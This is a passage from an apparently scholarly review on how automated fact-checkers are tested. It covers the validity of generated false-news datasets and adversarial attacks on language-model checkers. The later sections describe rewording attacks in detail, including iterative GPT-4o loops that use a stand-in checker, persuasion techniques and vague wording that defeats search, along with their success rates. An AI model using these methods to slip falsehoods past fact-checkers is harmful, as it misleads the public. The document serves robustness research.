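*Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that generated news may not be false if nobody checks for falsity during generation. Four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B (both 2024), wrote 10,794 narratives about recent events that were meant to mislead. GPT-4o mini kept the 8,201 that seemed credible and worth sharing. Two annotators then examined 150 of these and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. The annotators often disagreed about whether an item was true or merely unverifiable, so the first two counts are uncertain, but they agreed completely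 about which of the items they both rated were problematic.

If a test had labelled the 114 true narratives false, a checker that correctly accepted them all would have been marked wrong on every one. Kanaan and colleagues therefore don't present their results on this material as a measure of how well checkers detect falsehoods. For their main experiment, they wrote 196 false notices from fictional organisations, each with a genuine counterpart from the same organisation.

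Selecting for credibility probably made matters worse, since true statements are usually credible. The generation loop in the Duke experiment has the same weakness, because it ranks the surviving candidates by plausibility. If a true paraphrase gets past the filters, it will often be selected. If each of the eight candidates has a 1% chance of being such a paraphrase, about 8% of batches would contain at least one, so a filter that looks very accurate on single candidates could still let through a noticeable number of true stories.

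### The controls in the Duke experiment

The main safeguard is the contradiction vote, in which GPT-4o compares each candidate with the true story ten times. The candidate passes if at least nine comparisons find a conflict. This repetition protects well against occasional errors but much less against consistent ones. Assuming the votes are independent, a paraphrase of the true story that GPT-4o wrongly marks as a conflict in 50% of comparisons would pass only about 1% of the time, while one it wrongly marks in 90% of comparisons would pass 74% of the time.

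The vote also discards some real errors. A subtle error that GPT-4o detects on 70% of attempts would pass the vote only 15% of the time. The surviving items therefore mostly contain errors that GPT-4o can detect when given the true story, so when it later accepts these items as a checker, the errors are not too subtle for it. As a checker, it has to find the conflict in other outlets' reports without being told which one is relevant.

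The 60% overlap rule keeps the candidate close enough to the true story that comparing the two can settle most of its content. It can't establish that the candidate is false, because changing one word can make a story false, while changing a third of the words may leave it true. Some of the generator's changes are also debatable as falsehoods, such as imitated typing errors that turned "Mike" into "Mark" or "Libi" into "Nibi". A checker that treats a misspelt name as a slip and accepts the rest of the story is doing much what a sensible reader would do.

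Exact copies of the true stories and all NBC pages are removed from the search results so that the checker can't find the error by comparing NBC's original with the nearly identical false version. This is only partly effective, because news outlets reprint one another's text. For the Iranian election story, the in-house search still returned three reports under almost the same headline, and one of them repeated NBC's opening sentence nearly word for word. If only NBC covered a story, the removal may take away the only page that could refute the false version.

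The 29 pairs that the researchers removed by hand, 7% of the total, had passed the vote although the rewrite didn't contradict the original. The effect of leaving such items in is easy to estimate. A true item with the label "false" should score about as high as any other true story, so it wins about half of its comparisons with them. If such items make up a share q of the false set, then

measured AUC-ROC = (1 − q) × real AUC-ROC + q × 50%

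With q at 7%, a perfect checker could score only 96.5%, and one with a real score of 84.8% would appear to score 82.4%. This distortion is small next to the 17.5 points GPT-4o lost over the six rounds. In a comparison of 100 pairs, failed rewrites were about equally common in the first and last rounds, at around 7%, so they can't explain the fall.

The researchers judged 100 last-round items themselves, using Google, in shuffled order and without the paired true stories. They got 99 right, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 95% to just under 100%. This is good evidence that the labels are right and that a person can find the answer, but weaker evidence that the checker could have found it. The paper doesn't mention blocking NBC's pages during the human check, and the original story would have settled most items at once. The researchers had also designed the test and knew what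 sort of errors to look for.

### Details that no source can refute

A rewrite can be false even if the fact-checker can find no evidence to refute it. Suppose the generator changes only the reason for the Sunday opening in the Marrowby story, to a petition by schoolchildren. If only the outlet that published the original gave the real reason, and the tester has removed that outlet from the search, nothing in the remaining evidence contradicts the false reason. Other reports confirm the rest of the story, so a high score is reasonable.

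Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their generator may invent details that appear in no outside source, which forces the checker to rely on what it learned in training. Their scale from 1 to 10 has no option for "cannot tell". The checker can give such an item a middling score, which would still place it below a well-supported true story, but it has no reason to do so if the evidence confirms the rest of the item. Part of the measured loss may therefore come from gaps in the evidence rather than poor judgement. The 99% human result suggests that few items could not be refuted using the open web, though there may have been more once NBC was removed.

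The labels also depend on NBC having been right. The contradiction vote shows only that a rewrite conflicts with NBC's report, so a rewrite that happened to correct an NBC error would be labeled false. The researchers consider NBC reliable enough to assume its reports are correct. That assumption is probably reasonable for two weeks of mostly routine news, although early reports of casualties or vote counts often change.

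Newer collections also contain unverifiable material. Wang and colleagues had the first stage of generation checked by two researchers, who reviewed 480 articles and flagged 49. In 17, the model had corrected the false statement it was supposed to spread. Another 7 were refusals, 7 included a disclaimer that they were fiction, and the reviewers could not confirm the other 18 as true or false. The team then filtered the first three kinds out of the whole dataset and reports a 96% pass rate for the filtered sample. The filters did not target the 18 unconfirmable articles, which correspond to the other 4% (18 of the remaining 449).

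This review also came before a small model polished the articles, sometimes by adding true statements. The team screened the polished versions only for length, readability and repetition, so an article that lost its false statement during polishing could have stayed in the collection. This matters for interpreting the low detection rates on slightly distorted true claims, because softening one sentence may be enough to make such an article accurate again.

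Some generated falsehoods are hard to disprove even with a thorough search. For *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) assembled 5,880 articles using seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and had a fact-checking agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 search the web. Checking an article cost between 3 and 169 times as much as generating it. Some articles contained made-up claims that cited real institutions and government agencies, and the agent could not verify these claims without expert advice or data that isn't public. "Not enough information" is then the correct verdict on the available evidence, but a test that accepts only "false" will count it as an error.

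### False stories that run longer than true ones

Even when every label is correct, the true and false items may differ in some way unrelated to truth. In the Duke dataset, the true stories average about 41 words and the false ones 53. The generator tended to add explanations and qualifications as it rewrote, and the controls did not require the lengths to match.

A 12-word difference in length can greatly help a checker that learns from labelled examples. Suppose the lengths in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 words. A program that ignored the content and always rated the shorter item as more likely to be true would reach an AUC-ROC of about 66%, slightly better than the 64.9% that GPT-4o achieved on the last round with the in-house collection.

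The five checkers in the experiment could not learn to recognise the false stories by their style or length, because they received no labelled examples. The problem arises when someone trains a checker on some of these stories and tests it on others from the same set. Chen and colleagues warn that patterns in generated news may limit its value for training, and suggest having the same model paraphrase the true stories. This should reduce the difference in style, but someone would have to check that each paraphrase is still true and compare the lengths again.

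### Rewordings that lose the false claim

When the test starts from a false claim, the reworded claim has to contain the original falsehood, not just contradict the truth. In *AtomEval*, Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose an automatic check for this and apply it to 4,000 rewrites. GPT-4.1 (2025) and Mistral-7B (2023) each rewrote 400 refuted claims from FEVER, the collection based on Wikipedia, in five ways. The evidence stayed fixed, so no search was involved, and the generators received no feedback. The checkers were BERT, a small model of the same generation as RoBERTa, and Google's Gemma-7B (2024), both further trained on FEVER.

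AtomEval first splits a claim into atomic propositions. Each consists of a subject, a relation, an object and any modifiers that affect its truth, such as a date, a quantity, a negation or the word "only". One of the claims is that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010, while the evidence dates the film to 2007. The claim can be written as a single atom:

- subject: *Reign Over Me*
- relation: is
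- object: an American film
- modifier: made in 2010

The next step is the preservation gate. For each atom of the original claim, a separate language model trained to recognise when one sentence follows from another judges whether the atom still follows from the rewrite. Explicit rules also compare dates, quantities and words such as "only". The gate then multiplies the results:

H(C, C′) = ∏ Pres(a, C′), taken over all atoms a in C

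C is the original claim and C′ is the rewrite. Pres(a, C′) is 1 if the rewrite preserves atom a and 0 if it doesn't, so a single lost atom makes the product 0. The gate checks only for lost atoms, so a rewrite can add any amount of material as long as the original false claim can still be recovered from it.

Mistral-7B's rewrite of the film claim gives the year as 2007 and adds that some insiders put the filming in 2005. GPT-4.1's rewrite cites insider reports that the film was an American production made in 2010. Both rewrites changed the checker's verdict. Mistral's version fails the gate because it replaces the false date, 2010, with the correct one, which the checker had good reason to accept. GPT-4.1's version passes because it keeps the false date. One could object that the claim is now only that insiders reported this date, which might be true even if the date is wrong. But Cen and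 colleagues count the original claim as preserved, and most readers would probably still conclude that the film was made in 2010.

With the gate in place, the two success rates differ by one factor:

ASR = (1/N) × Σ 1[FV(C′ᵢ, Eᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

VASR = (1/N) × Σ 1[FV(C′ᵢ, Eᵢ) ≠ yᵢ] × H(Cᵢ, C′ᵢ)

N is the number of claims that the checker judged correctly before the rewrite. FV(C′ᵢ, Eᵢ) is its verdict on rewrite i given the evidence Eᵢ, and yᵢ is the correct label, which is always "refuted" here. 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. ASR counts every changed verdict, or flip, while the validity-aware attack success rate (VASR) counts only flips on rewrites that pass the gate. Across the two film rewrites, ASR is 2 out of 2 and VASR is 1 out of 2.

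### How many flips survive the gate

The results below cover two of the five kinds of rewrite, omission and complex rewording. In an omission, the generator removes or weakens details of the claim. In a complex rewording, it may combine several statements, make the timing harder to work out or use ambiguous names. Gemma-7B had judged 375 of the original claims correctly, and BERT had judged 331 correctly.

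| Checker | Generator | Kind of rewrite | Flips (ASR) | Valid flips (VASR) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B | Omission | 294 (78.40%) | 1 (0.27%) |
| Gemma-7B | GPT-4.1 | Omission | 154 (41.07%) | 8 (2.13%) |
| Gemma-7B | Mistral-7B | Complex | 256 (68.27%) | 33 (8.80%) |
| Gemma-7B | GPT-4.1 | Complex | 30 (8.00%) | 28 (7.47%) |
| BERT | Mistral-7B | Omission | 165 (49.85%) | 0 (0.00%) |
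| BERT | GPT-4.1 | Omission | 83 (25.08%) | 5 (1.51%) |
| BERT | Mistral-7B | Complex | 298 (90.03%) | 50 (15.11%) |
| BERT | GPT-4.1 | Complex | 189 (57.10%) | 171 (51.66%) |

The attack in the first row seems to defeat the checker on almost four claims in five, but only one of its successes is valid. Of the 293 invalid flips, 290 lost or weakened a detail that mattered to the claim's truth, and 133 replaced the falsehood with something the evidence supports (many did both). For example, one FEVER claim says that *Danger UXB*, a British television series, is a desk. GPT-4.1's omission turned this into the statement that *Danger UXB* is a television series. The checker correctly accepted the new statement, which counts as a successful attack under ASR.

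The omission results are extreme partly because Cen and colleagues instructed the generator to remove or weaken details. Earlier omission attacks removed information from the evidence, which doesn't alter the claim. Cen and colleagues adapted the idea to claims, so the gap between 294 and 1 doesn't show how far the published success rates of those earlier attacks are inflated.

Some attacks remain effective when only valid flips are counted. GPT-4.1's complex rewordings produced 171 valid flips against BERT, just over half of the claims that BERT had originally judged correctly. They produced only 28 against Gemma-7B, so much of this weakness seems specific to the older checker. Counting only valid flips also reverses the order of the generators. Mistral-7B has a much higher ASR against BERT than GPT-4.1 does, with 298 flips to 189, but it produced fewer than a third as many valid ones.

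Simpler filters miss the invalid rewrites. Many studies accept a rewrite if its sentence vector is close enough to that of the original, but changing a year or dropping "only" hardly changes the vector. On GPT-4.1's omissions against Gemma-7B, such a filter lowered the success rate only from 41.07% to 40.27%, while the gate lowered it to 2.13%. The similarity reward in the loop by Tian, Ho and Chen therefore calls for some caution. A language model's similarity ratings may be more discerning than a comparison of sentence vectors, but a high rating still doesn't guarantee that the rewrite kept the false statement.

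### How far to trust the gate

Cen and colleagues compared the gate with human annotators on 400 rewrites, 40 from each combination of generator and kind of rewrite. The gate agreed with the annotators on 350, or 87.5%. The reported precision and recall imply that it wrongly passed 40 invalid rewrites and wrongly rejected 10 valid ones. It therefore passed 210 rewrites, while the annotators accepted 180, so VASR is more likely to be too high than too low.

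The error rate evidently depends on the kind of rewrite. The gate passed 18% of the invalid rewrites in the audit (40 of 220). At that rate it would have passed about 53 of the 294 omissions that flipped Gemma-7B, but it passed only one. Missing details seem easy to spot, so more of the mistakes must be among the other kinds of rewrite. If 19% of the passes among GPT-4.1's complex rewordings were wrong, as in the audit overall, the valid success rate against BERT would fall from 52% to about 42%, which is still high.

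A small repair trial tested whether the flips depended on the lost content. The researchers took 40 flips that had failed the gate, 20 for each checker, and had GPT-4.1 restore the missing or altered details with as few changes as possible. All 40 then passed the gate, but only 9 still fooled the checker, 7 with BERT and 2 with Gemma-7B. The checkers rejected the other 31 once the falsehood was restored, as one would expect if the original flips were mostly reasonable responses to a changed claim. However, the researchers used the same gate to select the rewrites and to check the repairs, so the trial doesn't independently show that all 40 repairs were valid.

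All of this concerns short English claims with the evidence supplied. The extraction model also learned from the same five kinds of rewrites that appear in the test. For a news story with a dozen statements, only one of them false, someone would have to decide which atoms the generator must preserve.

### The discount in FEVER 2.0

The organisers of a 2019 competition had already tried to stop invalid items from inflating attack scores. In FEVER 2.0, some teams built checkers and others, called breakers, submitted up to 1,000 new claims each to defeat them. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2019), in *The Second Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER2.0) Shared Task*, scored each breaker by its potency:

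Potency(a) = cₐ × (1/|S|) × Σ (1 − f(Ŷₛ,ₐ, Yₐ)), summed over all checkers s in S

S is the set of checkers and |S| is their number. Yₐ is the set of correct answers to breaker a's claims, and Ŷₛ,ₐ is the set of answers checker s gives to them. f is the FEVER score, the share of claims for which the checker gives the right label and, unless that label is "not enough information", also finds a complete set of evidence. cₐ is the share of breaker a's claims that are grammatical, carry the right label and follow the task's guidelines. The organisers annotated every submitted claim to determine this share.

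The discount changed the ranking. The winning team, TMLab, had a correctness rate of 84.81% and a potency of 66.83%, while NbAuzDrLqg had 64.71% and 51.54%. Dividing potency by correctness gives the average error rate before the discount, which is 78.8% for TMLab and 79.6% for NbAuzDrLqg. Without the discount, NbAuzDrLqg would have come first instead of third among the three teams that qualified.

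Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues found a larger effect in a related experiment on six checkers, reported in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*. An automatic paraphrasing method had the highest error rate, 65.64%, but only 34% of its claims were correct, which reduced its potency to 22.32%, compared with 43.46% for unmodified FEVER claims. Some paraphrases used a synonym for the wrong sense of a word, and others replaced names with pronouns, so that nobody could tell whom the claim was about. Hand-written rules had the highest potency, 56.53%, but they also sometimes produced faulty claims. One rule turned the claim that *Chinatown*'s producer is a Gemini into a statement about a Gemini called "Chinatown's producer".

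The score for unmodified claims also shows how potency differs from an attack success rate. Potency measures how hard a set of claims is, including errors the checker would have made without any attack, whereas VASR starts from claims the checker had judged correctly.

The discount is also cruder than VASR. Suppose a breaker submits 100 claims and 60 are valid. The checker's answer differs from the label on 20 of the valid claims and all 40 invalid ones. Ignoring the evidence requirement, the formula gives 60% × 60% = 36%. VASR counts only errors on valid claims, which gives 20%. Multiplying by the correctness rate works only if the checker's answer differs from the label equally often on valid and invalid claims, and the omission results in AtomEval show how wrong that assumption can be.

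Thorne and Vlachos (2019) announced a rule before the competition, in *Adversarial attacks against Fact Extraction and VERification*, that avoids this problem. It removes the invalid claims, computes the error rate on the rest, and multiplies that rate by the share of claims that remain. In the example this is 20/60 × 60/100, or 20%. The rule requires judging whether every claim is valid, while the later formula also works with an estimate from a sample. For the six-checker experiment, the team annotated only about 100 claims per method.

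FEVER 2.0 also scored each checker's resilience, which is its average FEVER score over all the attacks, weighted by each breaker's correctness rate. Mistakes on a set with many faulty claims therefore lower a checker's score less. The most resilient checker, Papelo, reached 37.31%, although it had the second-lowest score of the eight on ordinary claims. In the six-checker experiment, the same system had mostly answered "not enough information" to rule-based attacks, a label that requires no evidence to count as correct. Weighting by correctness makes the test fairer to checkers, but a checker can still gain points by answering "not enough information".

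## Rewording false claims so that search and verification fail

Rewording a false claim can prevent a fact-checker from catching it, even if the meaning stays the same. For example, a false story might claim that Marrowby's council doubled the library's budget when the council's minutes record an increase of 10%. If the rewritten story refers to the town, the council and the library only indirectly, the search may not find the minutes. Even if it does, convoluted or emotional phrasing can make it harder for the model to detect the contradiction.

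A failed search can make a checker less accurate than it would be with no search. Usmanova and colleagues found that two Llama 3.1 models (2024) were less accurate on ClimateCheck's climate claims when given documents from a BM25 search than when given none. It also matters whether a rewording makes the search fail or makes the checker misread the documents, because the first problem calls for better search and the second for better reading.

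### Spelling changes, the older baseline

The older attacks alter characters by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing letters with digits or similar-looking foreign characters, or spelling words as they sound. People can usually still read the result, but the model receives unusual tokens. FactEval, a 2025 benchmark by Mamta and Cocarascu, applies 17 character and word manipulations to claims. Liu and colleagues report in their survey that typing errors, phonetic spellings and added tautologies did the most damage, and that all the models tested, including BERT, Llama 3 and Gemma 7B, remained vulnerable to small edits.

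Such edits succeed much less often against checkers that combine a language model with web search. *CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025) tested four older methods of changing characters or words on 500 political claims from PolitiFact, with at most ten queries per claim. These methods succeeded 0–1.2% of the time against Perplexity's Sonar model and 1.5–2.2% of the time against a research system that used GPT-4o mini and Google. In the paper's own method, GPT-4o rewrites the whole claim and a second GPT-4o agent revises the instructions after each failure. This method succeeded 20.0% and 40.3% of the time against the same two checkers, respectively.

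The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods. They require the checker's probabilities, which these services don't provide, so Bethany and colleagues tuned them on a small RoBERTa classifier that doesn't use search. The 46.9% average success rate they report for their own method also needs correcting, because it includes a 97% rate against ClaimBuster, an older fact-checking service. They counted "not enough information" as a wrong answer there, so a rewrite could succeed simply because ClaimBuster found nothing. The average over the other three checkers is 30%.

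### DECEIVE-AFC and its stand-in checker

*DECEIVE-AFC* (Ou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who can change the claim but not any documents. The attacker can read the checker's verdict and rationale but doesn't know which model or sources it uses. To avoid querying the target many times, the attacker develops the rewrites on a stand-in checker and submits only the finished versions.

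The rewrites fall into three broad groups. Some make the important words less prominent, so the search tends to return related but unhelpful pages. Others add distractions or complicated grammar, which makes the claim harder to compare with the evidence. The rest turn a simple statement into one that the checker can verify only by combining several facts, so a mistake at any step can make the verdict wrong.

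GPT-4o writes a candidate rewording, and the stand-in, GPT-4o-search-preview, searches the web and returns a verdict and rationale. GPT-4o then compares these with the response to the original claim. A semantic guard checks that the meaning has stayed the same, and a planner decides whether to stop, refine the candidate or try another strategy. The loop runs for at most ten rounds, with each later round adding less.

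Ou and colleagues tested the finished rewrites on 1,642 claims from MOCHEG, a collection of real-world claims, about half of them true. The three targets were DEFAME, the agentic checker introduced earlier; HiSS (2023), which splits a claim into parts and answers questions about each; and LEMMA (2024), which writes several search queries per claim. The spelling changes in the table are four manipulations from FactEval.

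| Checker | Accuracy on original claims | After spelling changes | After DECEIVE-AFC | Attack success rate of DECEIVE-AFC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-search-preview (stand-in) | 90.5% | not run | 57.4% | 36.6% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 70.6% to 73.1% | 53.7% | 31.4% |
| HiSS | 77.5% | 69.1% to 73.4% | 61.9% | 19.5% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 55.2% to 59.7% | 51.1% | 18.8% |

Guessing would give about 50%, so DEFAME and LEMMA had little accuracy left. The attack carried over well from the stand-in to DEFAME and less well to the other two. On LEMMA, replacing letters with digits already cost 11 of the 15 points that DECEIVE-AFC cost. (HiSS refused to judge many of the claims with digits in them, so its range covers only three manipulations.)

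It is less clear what the rewrites defeated. Ou and colleagues explain the stand-in's 90.5% by its search often finding a published fact-check of the same claim, including the verdict. Because of this label leakage, the loop could succeed by hiding a claim from its own fact-check. They also describe no step that removes fact-checking sites from the targets' searches, so part of DEFAME's 25-point loss may come from no longer finding the published verdict. That would be a weakness in a checker that relies on published fact-checks, but readers could infer little from it about how well the checker weighs independent evidence.

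The checker's rationales don't show whether the search or the reasoning failed. After successful attacks, they shared less wording with the rationales for the original claims than after failed ones (a ROUGE-L overlap of 0.32 against 0.47). Ou and colleagues take this as a sign that the attacks work by changing how the checker uses evidence. But a rationale for the opposite verdict would differ a good deal whichever step had failed.

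### Checking the meaning during the attack

Ou and colleagues also ran the loop without the semantic guard against the stand-in, keeping the final validity check. The rewrites changed slightly more verdicts, 43.3% instead of 42.1%, but the valid success rate, which counts only rewrites that pass the final check, fell from 36.6% to 23.1%. The final check rejected 47% of the rewrites that changed a verdict, compared with 13% when the guard was in place.

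The likely reason is that the unguarded loop accepted the first rewrite that changed the verdict, even if it had drifted from the claim. With the guard, the loop kept looking for a rewrite that changed the verdict and kept the claim's meaning. A tester who only discards invalid rewrites afterwards will therefore underestimate a careful attacker. This applies to the low valid success rates in AtomEval, where Cen and colleagues had each generator write one version per claim and strategy, without feedback.

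### Persuasive wording

Propagandists often use slogans, appeals to patriotism, and claims that everybody agrees. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether such rhetoric also misleads automated fact-checkers. They had a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B (2024), rewrite claims using 23 persuasion techniques, and instructed it to leave the facts unchanged and keep the length within 20% of the original.

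A trained annotator then judged 30 rewrites per technique against the correct evidence, without seeing the original claims. The researchers dropped eight techniques because no more than 80% of their rewrites kept the original label. Appeals to fear did worst, with 2 of 30 keeping it. Across the 15 retained techniques, an average of 90% of rewrites kept the label, and most of the rest had become impossible to verify.

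The main checker was RoBERTa, trained on ordinary claims from FEVER and from FEVEROUS, a related collection with longer claims and evidence that includes tables. The researchers gave it the correct evidence, so failed searches couldn't affect the results. They calculated its average accuracy across all 15 techniques, which is equivalent to the attacker choosing one at random, and its worst-case accuracy, where the attacker picks the most damaging rewrite of each claim.

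| Wording of the claim | Accuracy on FEVER | Accuracy on FEVEROUS |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% | 89.4% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 91.2% | 88.2% |
| Typing errors | 86.9% | 87.7% |
| Synonyms | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| Persuasion, random choice | 76.4% | 72.6% |
| Persuasion, worst case | 16.4% | 25.0% |

Persuasive rewording hurt performance more than any of the ordinary rewordings, even when the persuasion technique was chosen at random. The weakness isn't limited to RoBERTa or to models trained on these collections. Llama-3-8B (2024), used without such training, saw its score on FEVER fall from 89.3% to 77.1% with a randomly chosen technique and to 15.3% in the worst case. Leite and colleagues tested no large proprietary models because they wanted others to be able to reproduce their results.

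### Evasion and sabotage

These accuracy figures combine two opposite kinds of error. In evasion, a false claim passes as true. In sabotage, the checker rejects a true claim as false. Leite and colleagues report both for RoBERTa, as shares of the claims it had judged correctly in their original wording:

| Error and choice of technique | FEVER, no evidence | FEVER, correct evidence | FEVEROUS, no evidence | FEVEROUS, correct evidence |
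|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion, random | 30.6% | 7.0% | 31.8% | 3.9% |
| Evasion, worst case | 99.6% | 75.9% | 99.7% | 43.4% |
| Sabotage, random | 21.7% | 39.2% | 29.9% | 44.9% |
| Sabotage, worst case | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

Evidence protected RoBERTa against evasion but made sabotage more common, so most of the fall from 94.3% to 76.4% on FEVER came from true claims that RoBERTa now rejected. Someone trying to spread a falsehood would gain little from a random technique if the checker had the right documents.

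Some of the "false" verdicts on reworded true claims may be defensible. A persuasive rewrite of a true claim often adds something that the evidence doesn't contain, such as a statement that everyone is celebrating the fact. Leite and colleagues had removed the label "not enough information", so a checker that detected the unsupported addition could only answer "false". This probably doesn't explain all of the errors, because Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B were told to concentrate on the core factual statement and still fell to about 76% on FEVER with random techniques.

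A checker with this weakness would also mark true posts as false without any attacker involved, because people often express true claims as slogans or appeals to shared values. Ou and colleagues report a single success rate for true and false claims together, so DECEIVE-AFC's results can't show whether its rewrites have the same lopsided effect.

### How vague wording harms both stages

Leite and colleagues tested the search separately, with BM25 and with a dense retriever called Contriever. The table compares four techniques by evasion rate when the verifier is given the correct evidence and by loss of Recall@5, averaged over the two collections (a loss of 0.54 is 54 percentage points).

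| Technique | Evasion, FEVER | Evasion, FEVEROUS | Recall@5 loss, BM25 | Recall@5 loss, Contriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague wording | 38% | 15% | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Repetition | 25% | 10% | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Slogan | 7% | 18% | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Appeal to authority | 7% | 4% | 0.07 | 0.02 |

Repetition barely affects the search because it mostly adds words that were already in the claim. Yet RoBERTa failed to recognize a quarter of the repetitive false claims on FEVER as false, even when it was given the refuting evidence. One of them repeated the title *The Hunger Games* and then called it a series of three films, while the evidence gave the number as four. The reworded claim was still false, so this is a clear failure of verification.

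Vague wording does the most damage at both stages because it removes the names the retriever searches for and the exact figures the model compares. Contriever lost less than BM25, presumably because it can connect related words, but it can't restore a missing name. Even without rewording, dense retrievers aren't always better. On the real-world claims of AVeriTeC, Usmanova and colleagues found that simple word matching placed 12.6% of the relevant documents in the top five, compared with less than 8% for the two competition systems.

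The study never passes the retrieved documents to the verifier, so the combined effect is unknown. When RoBERTa judged vague rewrites of FEVER claims without evidence, 73% of the false ones passed. A failed search could therefore push evasion well above 38%, unless the checker gives no verdict when it finds nothing relevant.

### Whether a vague rewrite is still false

Vague wording is a flawed attack because it may remove the detail that made the claim false, for example by changing a claim that a library's budget doubled into a claim that the library received "considerably more money".

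Leite and colleagues required each rewrite to keep the original claim's label, and 28 of the 30 vague rewrites in their sample did. In one of their published examples, the false claim that the Malaysian plover's eggs take 50 days to hatch becomes a claim that they take about a month and a half. According to the evidence, they take about 30 days. The new figure is less precise but still wrong, and a checker with that evidence should reject it.

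In the same example, the rewrite refers to the bird only as "the species", so a reader who sees it alone can't tell which bird it is about. The annotator could work this out from the correct evidence, but a retriever has only the sentence. Part of the large loss in recall may therefore come from claims that nobody could look up. AtomEval's preservation test, which requires every detail of the original claim to be recoverable, would probably reject this rewrite for the missing name and the blurred number. Another rewrite turns the claim that a film's ending is unrelated to Thanksgiving into a "nuanced disconnect" from the holiday season, and it's hard to say what evidence would refute that.

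Thirty items are also too few to settle the matter, since with 28 valid, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 99%. A checker that works properly is also more likely to pass an invalid rewrite than a valid one, so invalid rewrites will be overrepresented among the successful attacks. If 7% of the vague rewrites were invalid and all of them passed, they would account for about 7 of the 38 points of evasion on FEVER. At 22%, they would account for more than half. Leite and colleagues cite earlier research that found human fact-checkers disagreed substantially about vague claims. They use this to explain why the attack works, but it is equally a reason to doubt that the rewrites should be labelled "false".

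DECEIVE-AFC is open to a similar objection. During refinement, the sentence vectors of the original and rewritten claims must have a similarity of at least 0.85, and a separate model must judge that each claim follows from the other. The final evaluation lowers the threshold to 0.7 and requires only that the claims don't explicitly contradict each other. "Considerably more money" doesn't contradict "twice as much", so a rewrite that had lost the falsehood could pass. As a safeguard, Ou and colleagues had people review the rewrites that met only the looser standard, but they don't report how many successes depended on this review or how often the reviewers agreed. This makes the 31.4% success rate on DEFAME hard to compare with AtomEval's valid rates.

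Newer models show the same ambiguity on a smaller scale. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (Wu, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 open models, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL, on scientific claims with a table or figure as evidence. Ordinary polishing by a language model had little effect, and most models showed no significant drop in accuracy under any kind of rewriting. But a more cautious tone made all 11 models 2 to 9 percentage points more likely to call a refuted claim supported. Inserting a single hedging word raised that probability by 1 to 4 points.

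That shift may be reasonable, because "about 46.6%" covers more values than "46.6%" and a careful reader should be slightly more willing to accept it. Wu and colleagues intended to change only the style, but their four annotators judged only 82% of a sample of rewrites consistent with the originals, and often disagreed about which ones had changed in meaning.

### What the worst case assumes

The worst-case attacker in the persuasion study sees the checker's probability for all 15 versions of a claim and submits the one with the greatest error. Much of the resulting fall to 16.4% follows from having 15 attempts. If each rewrite had an independent 7% chance of evasion, at least one of the 15 would succeed for 66% of claims, compared with the 75.9% measured on FEVER. On FEVEROUS, a 3.9% chance per rewrite would give 45%, and the measured figure was 43.4%.

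Choosing the worst version of each claim also favours faulty rewrites. About 10% of the retained rewrites no longer had a verifiably correct label. If these were spread independently over the techniques, 79% of claims would have at least one among their 15 versions, and the attacker would often pick it. Leite and colleagues checked the validity of a random sample rather than the versions the worst-case attacker chose, so the real worst case is probably less severe than the 16.4% figure.

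They describe the worst case as an upper bound, but it applies only to attackers limited to these 15 rewrites. They used a small model to generate the rewrites, and they expect that a more capable one might make some of the weaker techniques effective. Related work on question answering suggests that better checkers won't entirely remove the problem. In *Hallucination-R1* (2026), larger models made fewer errors on a single paraphrase of a question but still failed on some of the worst paraphrases.

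Real attackers usually have less access. In *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) estimate that social media platforms let each user post between 10 and 100 times a day, and they limit their own attack to 50 attempts per text. The attack still relies on the checker's numerical score, which ordinary users rarely see. The researchers kept this requirement so that platforms could use the method for testing but attackers couldn't apply it directly.

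Hiding the score offers only limited protection. The method of Bethany and colleagues needs only true-or-false verdicts and ten attempts, and it succeeded on 20% of claims against Perplexity's Sonar. DECEIVE-AFC had no feedback from its three targets and succeeded on 19% to 31%. The tests used different claims, checkers and standards of validity, so these rates can't be compared directly with the persuasion results. But they suggest that an attacker without access to scores can do considerably better than the 4% to 7% evasion rate of a randomly chosen persuasion technique.

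## How checkers misjudge news even with evidence in hand

A checker can receive genuine documents that settle a claim and still give the wrong verdict, even if nobody has reworded the claim to mislead it. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had a small open model, Qwen 3.5 9B, judge 293 claims from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC, and recorded whether it received the evidence that human annotators had relied on. In one version of the test, the search covered at most 52 passages, so it was unlikely to miss the evidence. The checker still made 62 errors on the 228 claims that had evidence, and it had the complete evidence for 56 of those errors.

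That share depends heavily on how well the search works. When the same checker had to search all of Wikipedia, or hundreds of archived web pages per claim, it made 90 errors on these claims, and the model had received all the annotated evidence in at most 20 of them. Verdict errors are common, but they make up most errors only when the search works well.

### True news that looks implausible

Without search, a model has to judge a new story by how well it fits what the model learned in training, and true news often fits badly. In the Duke experiment, GPT-4o (May 2024) gave the true NBC stories an average plausibility score of 7.8 out of 10, but some scored as low as 3.3. Chen and colleagues mention low scores for reports on Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s presidential campaign and on the White House responding to a Sesame Street character's Twitter account about inflation.

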